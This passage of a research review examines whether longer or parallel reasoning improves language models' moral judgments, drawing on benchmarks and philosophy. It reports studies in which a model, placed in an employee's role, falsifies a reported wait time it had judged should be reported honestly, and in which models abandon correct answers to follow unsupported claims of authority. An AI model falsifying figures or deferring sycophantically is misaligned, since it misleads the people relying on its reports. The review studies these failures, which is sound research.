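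Reasoning written before the choice tended to appeal more to duties and principles, while explanations written afterwards appealed more to consequences. A later explanation is therefore a poor guide to how the model would have reasoned beforehand. It has to justify a choice already made, whereas earlier reasoning can still affect the choice. The difference also depends on how the researchers classified reasons. For example, protecting the vulnerable could be classified as a duty, or as a concern about consequences if the reason for protecting them is that they would suffer more.

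Asking for the explanation before the verdict can also change the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked ordinary models to explain first, the share of verdicts that blamed one party alone fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, and more verdicts spread the blame or blamed no one. The models may have taken more of the mitigating circumstances into account, or writing about both sides may just have made a balanced verdict more likely.

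### Giving in to pressure

Reasoning can also make a model more likely to follow bad advice. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two options each, then asked again with an added claim that experts or most people favored one option, but no argument for it. It treated the labels of ETHICS, an established benchmark, as the correct answers to the moral questions.

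They measured two rates. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when the added claim favors the wrong option. The beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when the claim favors the right one. The ratio

A = BCR / HCR

is above 1 if a model follows good advice more readily than bad. If it follows both equally often, A is 1, and a change of answer says nothing about whether the answer improved.

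On moral questions, asking for brief reasoning before the answer raised harmful compliance from 37.1% to 50.7%. Beneficial compliance rose about as much, from 36.8% to 51.0%, so the average ratio of beneficial to harmful compliance stayed close to 1. On factual questions, the models favored good advice, but reasoning reduced the average ratio from 1.58 to 1.18. In both areas, reasoning made models more responsive to pressure but no better at judging whether to follow it.

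Much of the average increase on moral questions comes from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose harmful compliance rose from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without it, the average rises only from about 40% to 46%. GPT-4o's harmful compliance also rose, from 13.1% to 34.1%, but three of the nine models became less compliant when they reasoned.

A more serious problem is that the models scored 50.3% on the moral questions before any pressure, no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, it has no basis for accepting correct advice more often than incorrect advice, so one would expect a ratio near 1. GPT-4o scored only 48.6%, which suggests that how the researchers posed the questions may have been partly responsible. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning can increase compliance than that models cannot judge moral advice.

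Kim and Flanigan also classified 500 chains in which a model had given in to a misleading claim. In 81.6% of the moral cases, the claim had influenced the reasoning, which never reached the benchmark's answer. In another 16.0%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer, but the model then gave the other one. A longer chain thus offers little protection if the model accepts a bad premise at the start and builds on it.

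### Acting on a moral judgment

Reasoning had a more encouraging effect in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether models do what they judge to be right. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. If the average is below 30, the hospital will receive a bonus that would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. In one prompt, the model has to say what Dana should do. In a separate prompt, it is put in Dana's place and has to choose an action.

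OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but when put in Dana's place it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios selected for analysis, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. Of the five models tested, only this one and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct clearly showed this kind of effect from pressure across the full set of scenarios.

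Reblitz-Richardson then gave both models up to 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake before acting. As a control, the models had the same token limit to restate the situation without evaluating it. Compared with the control, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the wrongful action by 7.7 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 35.0 points for Llama. The improvement therefore came from what the models wrote about, rather than simply from writing before they acted. For Llama, even 64 tokens of moral reasoning helped.

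The size of the effect is hard to compare between the two models. Llama finished reasoning within the limit 90% of the time, but OLMo-3 only 8%, so OLMo-3 usually had to act before it finished. For OLMo-3, adding one sentence that named the relevant moral norm produced about a third of the improvement. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from reminding the model of a rule it already accepts.

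In most of these scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful choice. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson built another 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure would let an absent third party suffer a loss. The model could follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the person in charge of approvals, which would be too late to help.

Reasoning made models less likely to protect the third party. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the procedure in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it. Reasoning switched it from breaking the procedure to following it in 42 scenarios, and from following it to breaking it in two. The probability of the protective action also fell by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 points in Llama, though Llama mostly moved towards contacting the approver.

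Reblitz-Richardson reviewed ten of the scenarios and would have broken the procedure in nine. Some people would defend following it, since an AI system that breaks rules whenever it expects a good result could be dangerous. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned separately about which option was right, its judgment matched the action it took after reasoning in 25 of 31 clear cases. Reasoning can therefore make a model's judgment and action agree, but they may agree on the wrong option.

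### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Another way to evaluate moral verdicts without an answer key is to grade the reasoning behind them. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about them. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for an essential point. In one scenario, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give students fewer hints. One criterion, weighted +2, is recognizing that students who don't learn to think for themselves will do worse in tournaments.

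Another model checks which criteria a chain of thought meets. A chain satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding the fault. As the paper describes it, the score is essentially

100 × (weight of satisfied criteria) / (weight of all criteria),

ignoring the signs of the weights. The benchmark is meant to be neutral about the verdict. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 scenarios, and the two sets received almost the same average score. This neutrality suits questions with several defensible answers, but it also means that a high score does not show that the reasoning led to the right verdict.

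Models satisfied an average of about 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but fewer than half of the criteria for logically weighing one consideration against another. Their scores showed no clear relationship with their results in competition mathematics or programming. That comparison is imprecise because it covers only about a dozen models, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains from long chains of reasoning in mathematics carry over to moral questions.

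*MoReBench* does not settle whether longer reasoning is better, because a longer chain has more opportunities to mention whatever the criteria require. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, possibly because it wrote more of its reasoning out. The researchers therefore added a second score,

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters.

This correction penalizes length heavily. Chains averaging 3,000 characters with a score of 60 get a corrected score of 20, while chains averaging 6,000 characters with a score of 90 get 15, even though they satisfy far more criteria. The uncorrected score rewards extra text that happens to mention the right points, while the corrected score can penalize a thorough argument.

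Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* underestimates models. They had models write criteria for each scenario, as the human experts had done. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6–89.0% of the human criteria, weighted by importance. When the same models analyzed the scenarios instead, their answers scored 68–72. Even small, older models' lists covered over 80%, so these models could identify most of the considerations that their ordinary answers left out.

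Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria are too specific. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria that they classified as breaking this rule, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

More general criteria are easier to meet, so the higher scores after the rewrite don't show that the original standard was wrong. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models reason about these scenarios nearly as well as large ones, or the new criteria no longer distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning.

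The comparison of lists is more informative about what longer reasoning could add. If models can already name most of the relevant considerations when asked for a list, they do not need a very long chain to find them. To be useful, extra length would have to help them weigh these considerations and judge whether the conclusion follows. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that criteria of this kind do not test whether an argument is coherent and free of fallacies.

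### Far longer deliberation

None of these studies tested deliberation on the scale of the million-token example. *MoReBench* allowed up to 10,500 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, and it did not compare verdicts reached after different amounts of reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson did compare them on 16 scenarios, raising OLMo-3's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 2,048. The decision stayed the same on 12, and the four changes went in both directions. That is too few cases to show whether longer reasoning improves decisions, and 2,048 tokens is only about three pages.

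A better test would have one model reason about the same dilemmas for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, with several chains at each length and several fair wordings of each dilemma. Researchers could then measure how often two chains given different wordings reach different verdicts. If the disagreement shrank as the chains got longer, reasoning would be reducing the influence of the wording, which more votes on a single wording cannot do. If it stayed the same or grew, the verdict after long reasoning would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Even complete agreement would not prove the verdict correct.

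## Whether moral reflection has to proceed in sequence

A very long deliberation is worthwhile only if moral reflection needs that many consecutive steps. Many short verdicts cannot replace one long line of thought if each step depends on the one before, but if most steps are independent, separate thinkers could take them at the same time and reach a conclusion much sooner. Philosophers have described moral reflection in enough detail to show which parts must come after others.

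### Reflective equilibrium

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known description of moral reflection in 1971. A person starts with considered judgments, the moral judgments about cases that they make calmly, with adequate information and no personal stake. They then look for principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they can revise either one, and they then check the result for new conflicts. Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state in which principles and judgments fit together.

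The American philosopher Norman Daniels later developed Rawls's distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person only fits principles to their judgments about cases. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or how societies work, so a principle needs some support beyond the cases it was designed to fit.

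Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, provides a short example. Let wᵢ be the lifetime welfare of person i, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for that person.

1. **Principle.** The best population has the highest average welfare, (1/N) Σ wᵢ.
2. **Counterexample.** Everyone in some world lives in torment, at −100. Adding people at −90 raises the average, so the principle counts more torment as an improvement. Almost nobody accepts this.
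3. **Revised principle.** The best population has the highest total welfare, Σ wᵢ. Adding people at −90 now makes the world worse.
4. **New implication.** Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion. Two trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so the second population is better. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.
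5. **Second revision.** Only welfare above some critical level c counts in a life's favor, so the quantity to maximize is Σ (wᵢ − c). With c = 5, the first population scores 950 billion and the second −8 trillion.
6. **Another implication.** Adding one person at −100 changes the score by −105. Adding 53 people at 3 changes it by −106, although all their lives are worth living. Creating one tormented person is therefore better than creating the 53.

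At this point the person might go back to total welfare and decide that their judgment in step 4 was unreliable, since nobody can imagine two trillion lives. They might instead accept the implication in step 6, or look for a fourth principle. Rawls's procedure has no rule for choosing among these options.

### Steps that depend on earlier ones

The strongest reason to think moral reflection is serial is that an objection can only be raised after the idea it targets. There is no reason to introduce a critical level until someone notices what is wrong with maximizing total welfare, and no one can find the flaw in step 6 until the critical level has been proposed. If a thousand short chains each stopped after step 3, their answers might be almost unanimous for total welfare. But they would all have stopped before reaching the repugnant conclusion, just as the chains in the two-path graph example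 were too short to reach the part that mattered.

People also need a concept before they can use it in an argument. American activists began to use the term "sexual harassment" in the mid-1970s. Women had objected to particular acts before then, but the term let them recognize those acts as instances of one wrong. Later arguments about what employers owe their staff built on that concept.

Moral commitments can also conflict in ways that no one notices by examining them separately. A familiar puzzle, based on an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, involves three claims:

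- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Reviewers who each compared one pair would find no problem, but a reviewer who saw all three would. For a person with 30 commitments, 4,060 reviewers could check every set of three in parallel. Deciding what to give up is harder to divide among reviewers, because one might drop a claim that another's solution relies on. Someone therefore has to combine the repairs and check the result again.

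These arguments show that reflection is partly serial, but not that it needs a very long sequence of steps. The population example took six. Once someone has written down all three formulas, other people can test them against any number of cases in parallel, and a well-read person could have started with all three. Discovering the ideas took more sequential steps than considering them now requires. Nobody has shown that moral questions in general are inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense.

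### Many short thoughts in place of a long one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to replace one person's long thought with many short, organized ones. In his thought experiment, a man named Hugh has to answer a question and can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he also had the machine. Hugh can hand part of his question to what is in effect a copy of himself, who can hand parts of that part to further copies. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". When he proposed it, he considered it the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely. He has also used the idea to design training methods in which AI systems would imitate people who work for a short time, such as a day.

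Choosing where to buy a house shows how the work might be divided. One person could spend years visiting hundreds of cities and comparing their neighborhoods. With enough copies of that person, one could check a neighborhood's safety while another checked its prices. Other copies would combine these reports into a judgment of each neighborhood, and others would compare the neighborhoods.

This can save a great deal of time. Suppose each copy works for one day, half of it dividing a question into ten parts and half combining the answers, and the questions go down six levels. The copies at the bottom spend the whole day answering. The number of copies is

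1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111,

and together they do about 3,000 years of thinking in seven days. A majority vote over the same number of one-day thoughts would take just over a day, but every voter would start from the original question and none could use another's results.

The seven-day figure assumes that each copy can ask its ten questions at once. If every question depends on the answer to the previous one, only one copy can work at a time, and the organization takes as long as a single thinker would. In the population example, three copies could look for counterexamples to three principles in parallel, but a new principle suggested by their reports would need another round. Christiano's arrangement therefore means that no one person has to think for a long time, but steps that depend on earlier results must still happen in order.

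Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objects that an organization can understand something that none of its members do. He borrows John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky treats the whole system as understanding Chinese. The person inside doesn't understand the replies, so if the system orders a meal, that person's tastes don't influence the order. In the same way, a million kind and honest people could each spend a day on a small piece of a problem without seeing where it leads, and their kindness would not carry over to the result.

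His test case involves workers who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. He doubts that any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were carrying out a program that none of them understood. In that case, the program's goals would determine the result, whatever the workers valued.

Christiano agrees that a system of well-meaning parts can behave badly, but says that bad behavior has specific causes, such as a search for answers the workers will approve of, whether or not the answers are good. The aim is to combine the parts in ways that make the system more capable without introducing such a search. He concedes that the arrangement works no better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but expects that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thinks the remaining disagreement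 is about how far intellectual work can be divided, and hopes that experiments on simple tasks will settle it.

Moral arguments are usually much easier to follow than advanced mathematics. A worker could understand all six steps of the population example in a few minutes, so Yudkowsky's objection is less serious for the search for considerations and counterexamples. Zhu and Lazar found that models can already name most of the relevant considerations when asked for a list.

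The objection is stronger when applied to weighing those considerations. If the copy at the top learns only that a principle "survived four objections and failed two", they may endorse a conclusion that they would reject after reading the arguments. Someone has to consider the most important principles and cases together, and models in *MoReBench* were weak at such weighing.

### When the order changes the conclusion

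Reflection may also lead to different conclusions depending on the order of its steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this problem for a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after some ideal process of reflection, for instance with full information and unlimited time. On this view, the process makes the result correct, so there is no independent moral truth to check it against.

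Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too regards the book as brainwashing, but would regard it as insightful after reading it. Someone designing an ideal process of reflection has to decide whether to include the novel, and no further fact settles the matter. Even if the process includes every book, a person who reads the novel first may interpret the others differently from someone who reads it last.

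More information might not make the outcomes of reflection converge. Idealizing subjectivists usually hold that facts about the world can't determine what a person should want for its own sake. If so, a fully informed person still has to resolve conflicts among their own values. Reflective equilibrium also requires deciding how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case, and Carlsmith sees no neutral way to decide this. People could choose the weighting they would favor after ideal reflection, but they would first need to know which process of reflection was ideal.

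In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which determines the person's options, and a strategy for using them. One possible environment is a comfortable house with a superintelligent adviser who can run experiments on simulated copies of the person. The person could find out, for example, what they would value if they had read Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after a certain philosophy blog instead of before it.

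Ordering effects can arise because a person becomes more attached to a principle each time they reach equilibrium with it. For example, let a positive score mean that a person favors total welfare and a negative score mean that they favor a critical level. One argument adds 2 points to the score and another subtracts 3. After each argument, the person settles on the view the score favors, and their attachment to it moves the score 2 points further in that direction.

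| Order of arguments | After the first | With attachment | After the second | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, then −3 | +2 | +4 | +1 | Total welfare |
| −3, then +2 | −3 | −5 | −3 | Critical level |

Without attachment, the score would be −1 in either order. If there is a moral truth, the attachment is a bias, and a good reasoner would try to remove it. If there isn't, forming attachments may be part of how a person comes to have definite values. Gloor argues that people have to become less open-minded at some stage of reflection, because someone who never forms convictions may never reach a conclusion. But there is no obviously correct time to start forming them. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when different runs of that person's reflection end in very different values.

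*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) compares the same two views of population, and the difference between them can matter a great deal. If the best way to maximize welfare is to create vast numbers of lives with low welfare, the ideal world on the critical-level view might achieve only about 1% of the possible value on the total view, and the ideal world on the total view might be worse than nothing on the critical-level view.

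A single long chain reaches only one endpoint, so it can't show that a different order would have led elsewhere. Suppose 70% of a model's possible deliberations would end with the total view and 30% with the critical-level view. One deliberation wouldn't show this split, but five independent ones would have an 83% chance of including both endpoints. Parallel chains serve a different purpose here than in voting, because the spread of conclusions matters more than which one is most common.

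If there is a moral truth and the deliberations disagree, at least some of them went wrong. If there is no moral truth, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI systems should act on a compromise, like a parliament whose seats reflect the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would adopt the total view and a fifth the critical-level view, those views would get 50% and 20% of the seats. The parliament would still need voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can choose them without making further value judgments.

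Carlsmith also considers the possibility that the endpoints share a good deal. Perhaps none of a person's plausible ideal selves would want to spend their life torturing cats, even if they disagree about more exotic questions. The person could then rely on what the endpoints have in common and leave the rest open.

But agreement is not always reassuring. An idea might persuade everyone who encounters it while reflecting, for reasons unrelated to its merits. It also doesn't help much that each thinker approves of how they reached their conclusion. Someone brainwashed into maximizing the number of paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led them to value paperclips.

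Reflection has no natural stopping point either. Carlsmith imagines defining a person's values as what ten copies of them would want after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity as a whole should go through a "long reflection" before it takes steps that it can't undo. People would first protect themselves against the most serious threats to their survival and then work out what kind of future to aim for. In a discussion of Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explains that he and, he believes, MacAskill imagined this happening before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Ord thinks the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and he has calculated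 that it could last up to millions of years before humanity lost an appreciable share of what it could achieve.

During this period, Ord would have people postpone only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until they knew that the risk was low or unavoidable. He does not propose a ban on all new technology. He would also avoid a formal structure, since philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have produced moral progress without one, and a fixed structure could trap people in a mistake.

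Thousands of years is a natural estimate for moral reflection if people do the thinking. If fast AI systems do most of it, calendar time is a poor measure, and some participants in later discussions have seriously considered a reflection lasting only weeks. The table compares three imaginary reflections with the same total thinking, measured in years of thought at human speed.

| Who does the thinking | Calendar time | Longest sequence of thought | Total thinking |
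|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 1 million AIs, each 1,000 times as fast as a person | 1 year | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 1 billion AIs, each as fast as a person | 1 year | 1 year | 1 billion years |

The last two take the same calendar time, but the faster AIs can take a thousand times as many steps that build on earlier conclusions. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much of moral reflection has to proceed in sequence.

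History provides mixed evidence. Moral progress has taken millennia, which might suggest that it needs a long sequence of steps. But Ord points out that for much of the past three thousand years, few people had the ability and freedom to think about moral questions, and many of those who did had no contact with one another. Some of the delay may therefore have come from having too few thinkers working in parallel and too little communication between them.

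A commenter on Wei Dai's essay attributes much moral progress to networks of people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. The commenter worries that AI would make such networks less varied, because a few models would supply a large share of the thinking. A billion copies of one model would add far less variety than a billion people, and Kohli's panel suggests that even models from different companies share many errors.

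Some moral evidence also takes calendar time to collect. The commenter describes a high-school student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in their first month of work that they hate it. Societies, too, may need to live with a change before they can judge it. Faster thinking would shorten the debate about the change but not the time needed to experience it, unless AI systems could simulate that experience accurately.

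Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts that a lack of time to think is humanity's main problem, and lists several flaws that extra time might not fix. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realize how bad. They compete for status in ways that often discourage careful thought. Flattery and plausible philosophical arguments can easily mislead them, and they don't understand the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to improve at it. Wei Dai therefore prefers to speak of a "long self-correction", with no guarantee of success.

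In reply, Ord largely accepts the list and regards correcting such flaws as part of the long reflection, although he is not sure exactly what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy. The two disagree more about the order. Ord would remove the immediate threats to humanity's survival before starting the reflection. He expects any traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Wei Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has corrected most of its flaws, since overconfident people might end the reflection early or steer it permanently in the wrong direction.

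Wei Dai's doubt also applies to a single AI model. Longer moral reflection, like extra rounds of revision in mathematics and programming, may help little unless the model can detect its mistakes.

### Philosophy without an answer key

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, considers how AI systems might answer philosophical questions even though the answers are generally impossible to verify. The essay gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that even if such systems fell short, they would probably get closer than humans do.

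Part of the argument is that people already know things they can't verify. For example, they know that there are stars too far away for anyone ever to observe, and that no leprechaun appeared in an empty bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet they acquired a general ability to reason that also works on philosophical questions. AI developers could aim for philosophical ability directly. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so AI systems could do it quickly.

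This supports the possibility of philosophical knowledge better than success on disputed moral questions. Nearly everyone agrees about the leprechaun, while philosophers who have spent their careers on population ethics still disagree about it. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started with wrong intuitions could stay wrong.

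One proposal in the essay is a ladder of evaluators. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without rewarding agreement with the graders' own views. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, and each generation would then grade the next. The ladder relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, much as a reader can tell that Parfit's work is excellent without being able to write it. The steps have to happen in order because each generation needs evaluators from the one before, but many evaluators could work in parallel at each step.

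Becoming more skilled at moral philosophy might not bring someone closer to the truth. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that enough skill may reveal which moral theory is true, just as enough knowledge of biology reveals that evolution is true. But biologists had fossils and experiments to help them reach agreement, and moral philosophers have nothing equivalent.

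A second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, would use tests from outside philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test the systems on checkable questions in areas such as mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the one that did best the philosophical questions.

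The plan assumes that good reasoning about checkable questions is also good reasoning about morality. Carlsmith questions a similar assumption about reflective equilibrium. Scientists may favor simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple, but this reason doesn't extend to moral principles if there is no independent moral truth. If there is a moral truth, the plan is more promising, though the best forecaster might still have poor moral intuitions.

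Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. Suppose a moral question has five possible answers, and each of three methods has a 40% chance of giving the right one and a 15% chance of giving each of the four wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the probability that an answer all three give is correct is

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 4 × 0.15³) ≈ 83%.

If all three instead take their answer from the same body of human writing, they will give the same answer whether it is right or wrong, and the probability stays at 40%. Training different systems to reason in different ways would not by itself make their errors independent, because they could still learn the same moral intuitions from their training text.

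## Dividing a compute budget between moral verdicts and reflection

Moral questions don't come with an answer key, so researchers can't try several ways of dividing a compute budget and keep the most accurate. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

### A budget of 63 units

Suppose that 63 units of compute buy 63 short chains, seven medium chains at nine units each, or one long chain. The question has two possible answers, and longer chains are more often right. Condorcet's formula gives these results:

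| Chains | Cost of each | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 short | 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 7 medium | 9 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 1 long | 63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The seven medium chains do best, although each is less accurate than the long one. The short chains do worst because each is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, which makes their majority even more likely to be wrong. If each short chain were right with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45, their majority would be right with probability 0.79, and they would do best. They do better than the long chain once each is right with probability of about 0.533, and better than the medium chains at about 0.542.

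On a moral question, researchers can't measure these accuracies. They can only count how often chains of each length give each verdict. Suppose they find that short chains call embryo selection "wrong" 55% of the time, while medium chains call it "not wrong" 62% of the time and long chains 70% of the time. The chance that each method returns the correct verdict then depends on which verdict is correct:

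| Chains | If "not wrong" is correct | If "wrong" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 63 short | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 7 medium | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 long | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The same counts fit both columns, so drawing more samples cannot help us choose between them. The shift towards "not wrong" in longer chains is evidence for that verdict only if longer reasoning improves moral verdicts, perhaps by taking more into account, and the comparison was supposed to test whether it does.

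### Four designs

Even without knowing the accuracies, one can compare designs by what they reveal and how they fail.

| Design | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Many short verdicts | How the model leans, and whether the lean survives rewording | Every chain stops before an important objection |
| One long reflection | A full argument that a reader can check | An early mistake shapes the rest, and no other chain exposes it |
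| Several long reflections, compared at the end | Whether the conclusion depends on the starting point or the model | All of them make the same mistake |
| Reflections that exchange arguments | Whether a conclusion survives objections from other chains | The chains converge without good reason and lose facts and minority views |

A single long reflection is especially vulnerable to a bad start. Kim and Flanigan limited reasoning to a sentence or two in their main experiment, so they also ran some GPT-4o trials with up to 1,500 tokens. When the prompt claimed that a moral authority favored the wrong option, GPT-4o gave up an initially correct answer 10% of the time without reasoning, 32% with brief reasoning and 56% with the longer reasoning. The benchmark's labels are a doubtful standard of correctness, but the increase shows that the model deferred more to an unsupported claim of authority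 when it reasoned for longer.

Later arguments may not undo an early commitment. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then planted a rating that the model had not chosen, for instance by presenting it as the model's previous answer. When a model adopted the planted rating, they gave it an argument for its original view. Seven of the models each kept 26–47% of the adopted ratings despite this argument, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The prompt with the counterargument also repeated the planted rating, which may explain some of this persistence.

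### Agreement and disagreement among long chains

Running several long reflections can expose such problems, because disagreement among them limits how many can be right. Suppose ten reflections on a two-answer question split six to four. If the question has a correct answer, at most six of them reached it, which is clear even without an answer key. If all ten agree, they may all be right or all be wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee that any of them are right.

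Disagreement between reflections also shows where more work is needed. A model reflecting on embryo selection might conclude in one chain that it is permissible because it makes no child worse off, but object in another that it would pressure other parents to do the same. A reader can find the step where the two arguments diverge and direct further reasoning there.

How much agreement adds depends on how often the chains make the same mistake. Let a be the chance that a chain is right. Suppose that with probability c all the chains repeat one shared verdict, which is itself right with probability a, and that otherwise they reach their verdicts independently. In this simple model, c is also the correlation between two chains' errors. If three chains agree, the chance that they are right is

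(ca + (1 − c)a³) / (c + (1 − c)(a³ + (1 − a)³)).

With a = 0.7, as for the long chain above, three independent chains that agree are right 93% of the time.

Copies of one model are far from independent in this sense. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. The copies shared the model's usual error on each problem but not its random errors, as in other repeated sampling. If moral errors were correlated to the same degree, agreement among three copies would raise the chance of being right from 70% to only 71%, and agreement among three different models to 75%. Nobody can measure the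 correlation on disputed moral questions, because that would require knowing which verdicts are errors.

Using stronger models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Among the study's six strong models, those from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company.

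Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which all four tested models chose option D, although the answer key listed B. This could reflect a shared misconception or a flawed question.

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, weaker open models shared few errors with the strong ones, but they were wrong too often for that independence to help. A panel of six strong and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

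Models may also be becoming more alike. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences readers and models picked from the same documents. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The 2026 figure is over four times the agreement between two human readers. The task wasn't moral, but if moral verdicts follow the same trend, agreement among the newest models will be even weaker evidence.

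A better test is to start the reflections from opposing provisional verdicts or present the same arguments in different orders. If the reflections still reach the same conclusion, the starting point probably didn't determine it, although the model's training may have.

The comparison should also cover the reasons. Two reflections may both reject embryo selection, one because the genetic predictions are unreliable and the other because parents shouldn't choose their children's traits. Better predictions would remove the first objection but not the second. In the study by Machidon, three leading models agreed on 91% of moral labels. To compare their reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles that both models in a pair cited by the number that either cited. This overlap averaged 0.69 for everyday wrongs and 0.48 for questions about duties and excuses, compared with 0.42 and 0.27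 between two human annotators. The models therefore differed in their reasons more than their labels suggest, but less than the two annotators did.

### What discussion does to verdicts

Chains that exchange arguments could correct one another, because one may raise an objection that another missed. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested how discussion changes the moral verdicts of GPT-4.1 and five open models. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument about a dilemma and rated an action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

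The main dilemmas are about whether someone may harm one person to benefit more people. Discussion made the models more accepting of such harm. Across all the main dilemmas, it raised the log-odds of a higher rating by β = 0.31, which multiplies the odds by e^β, or 1.36.

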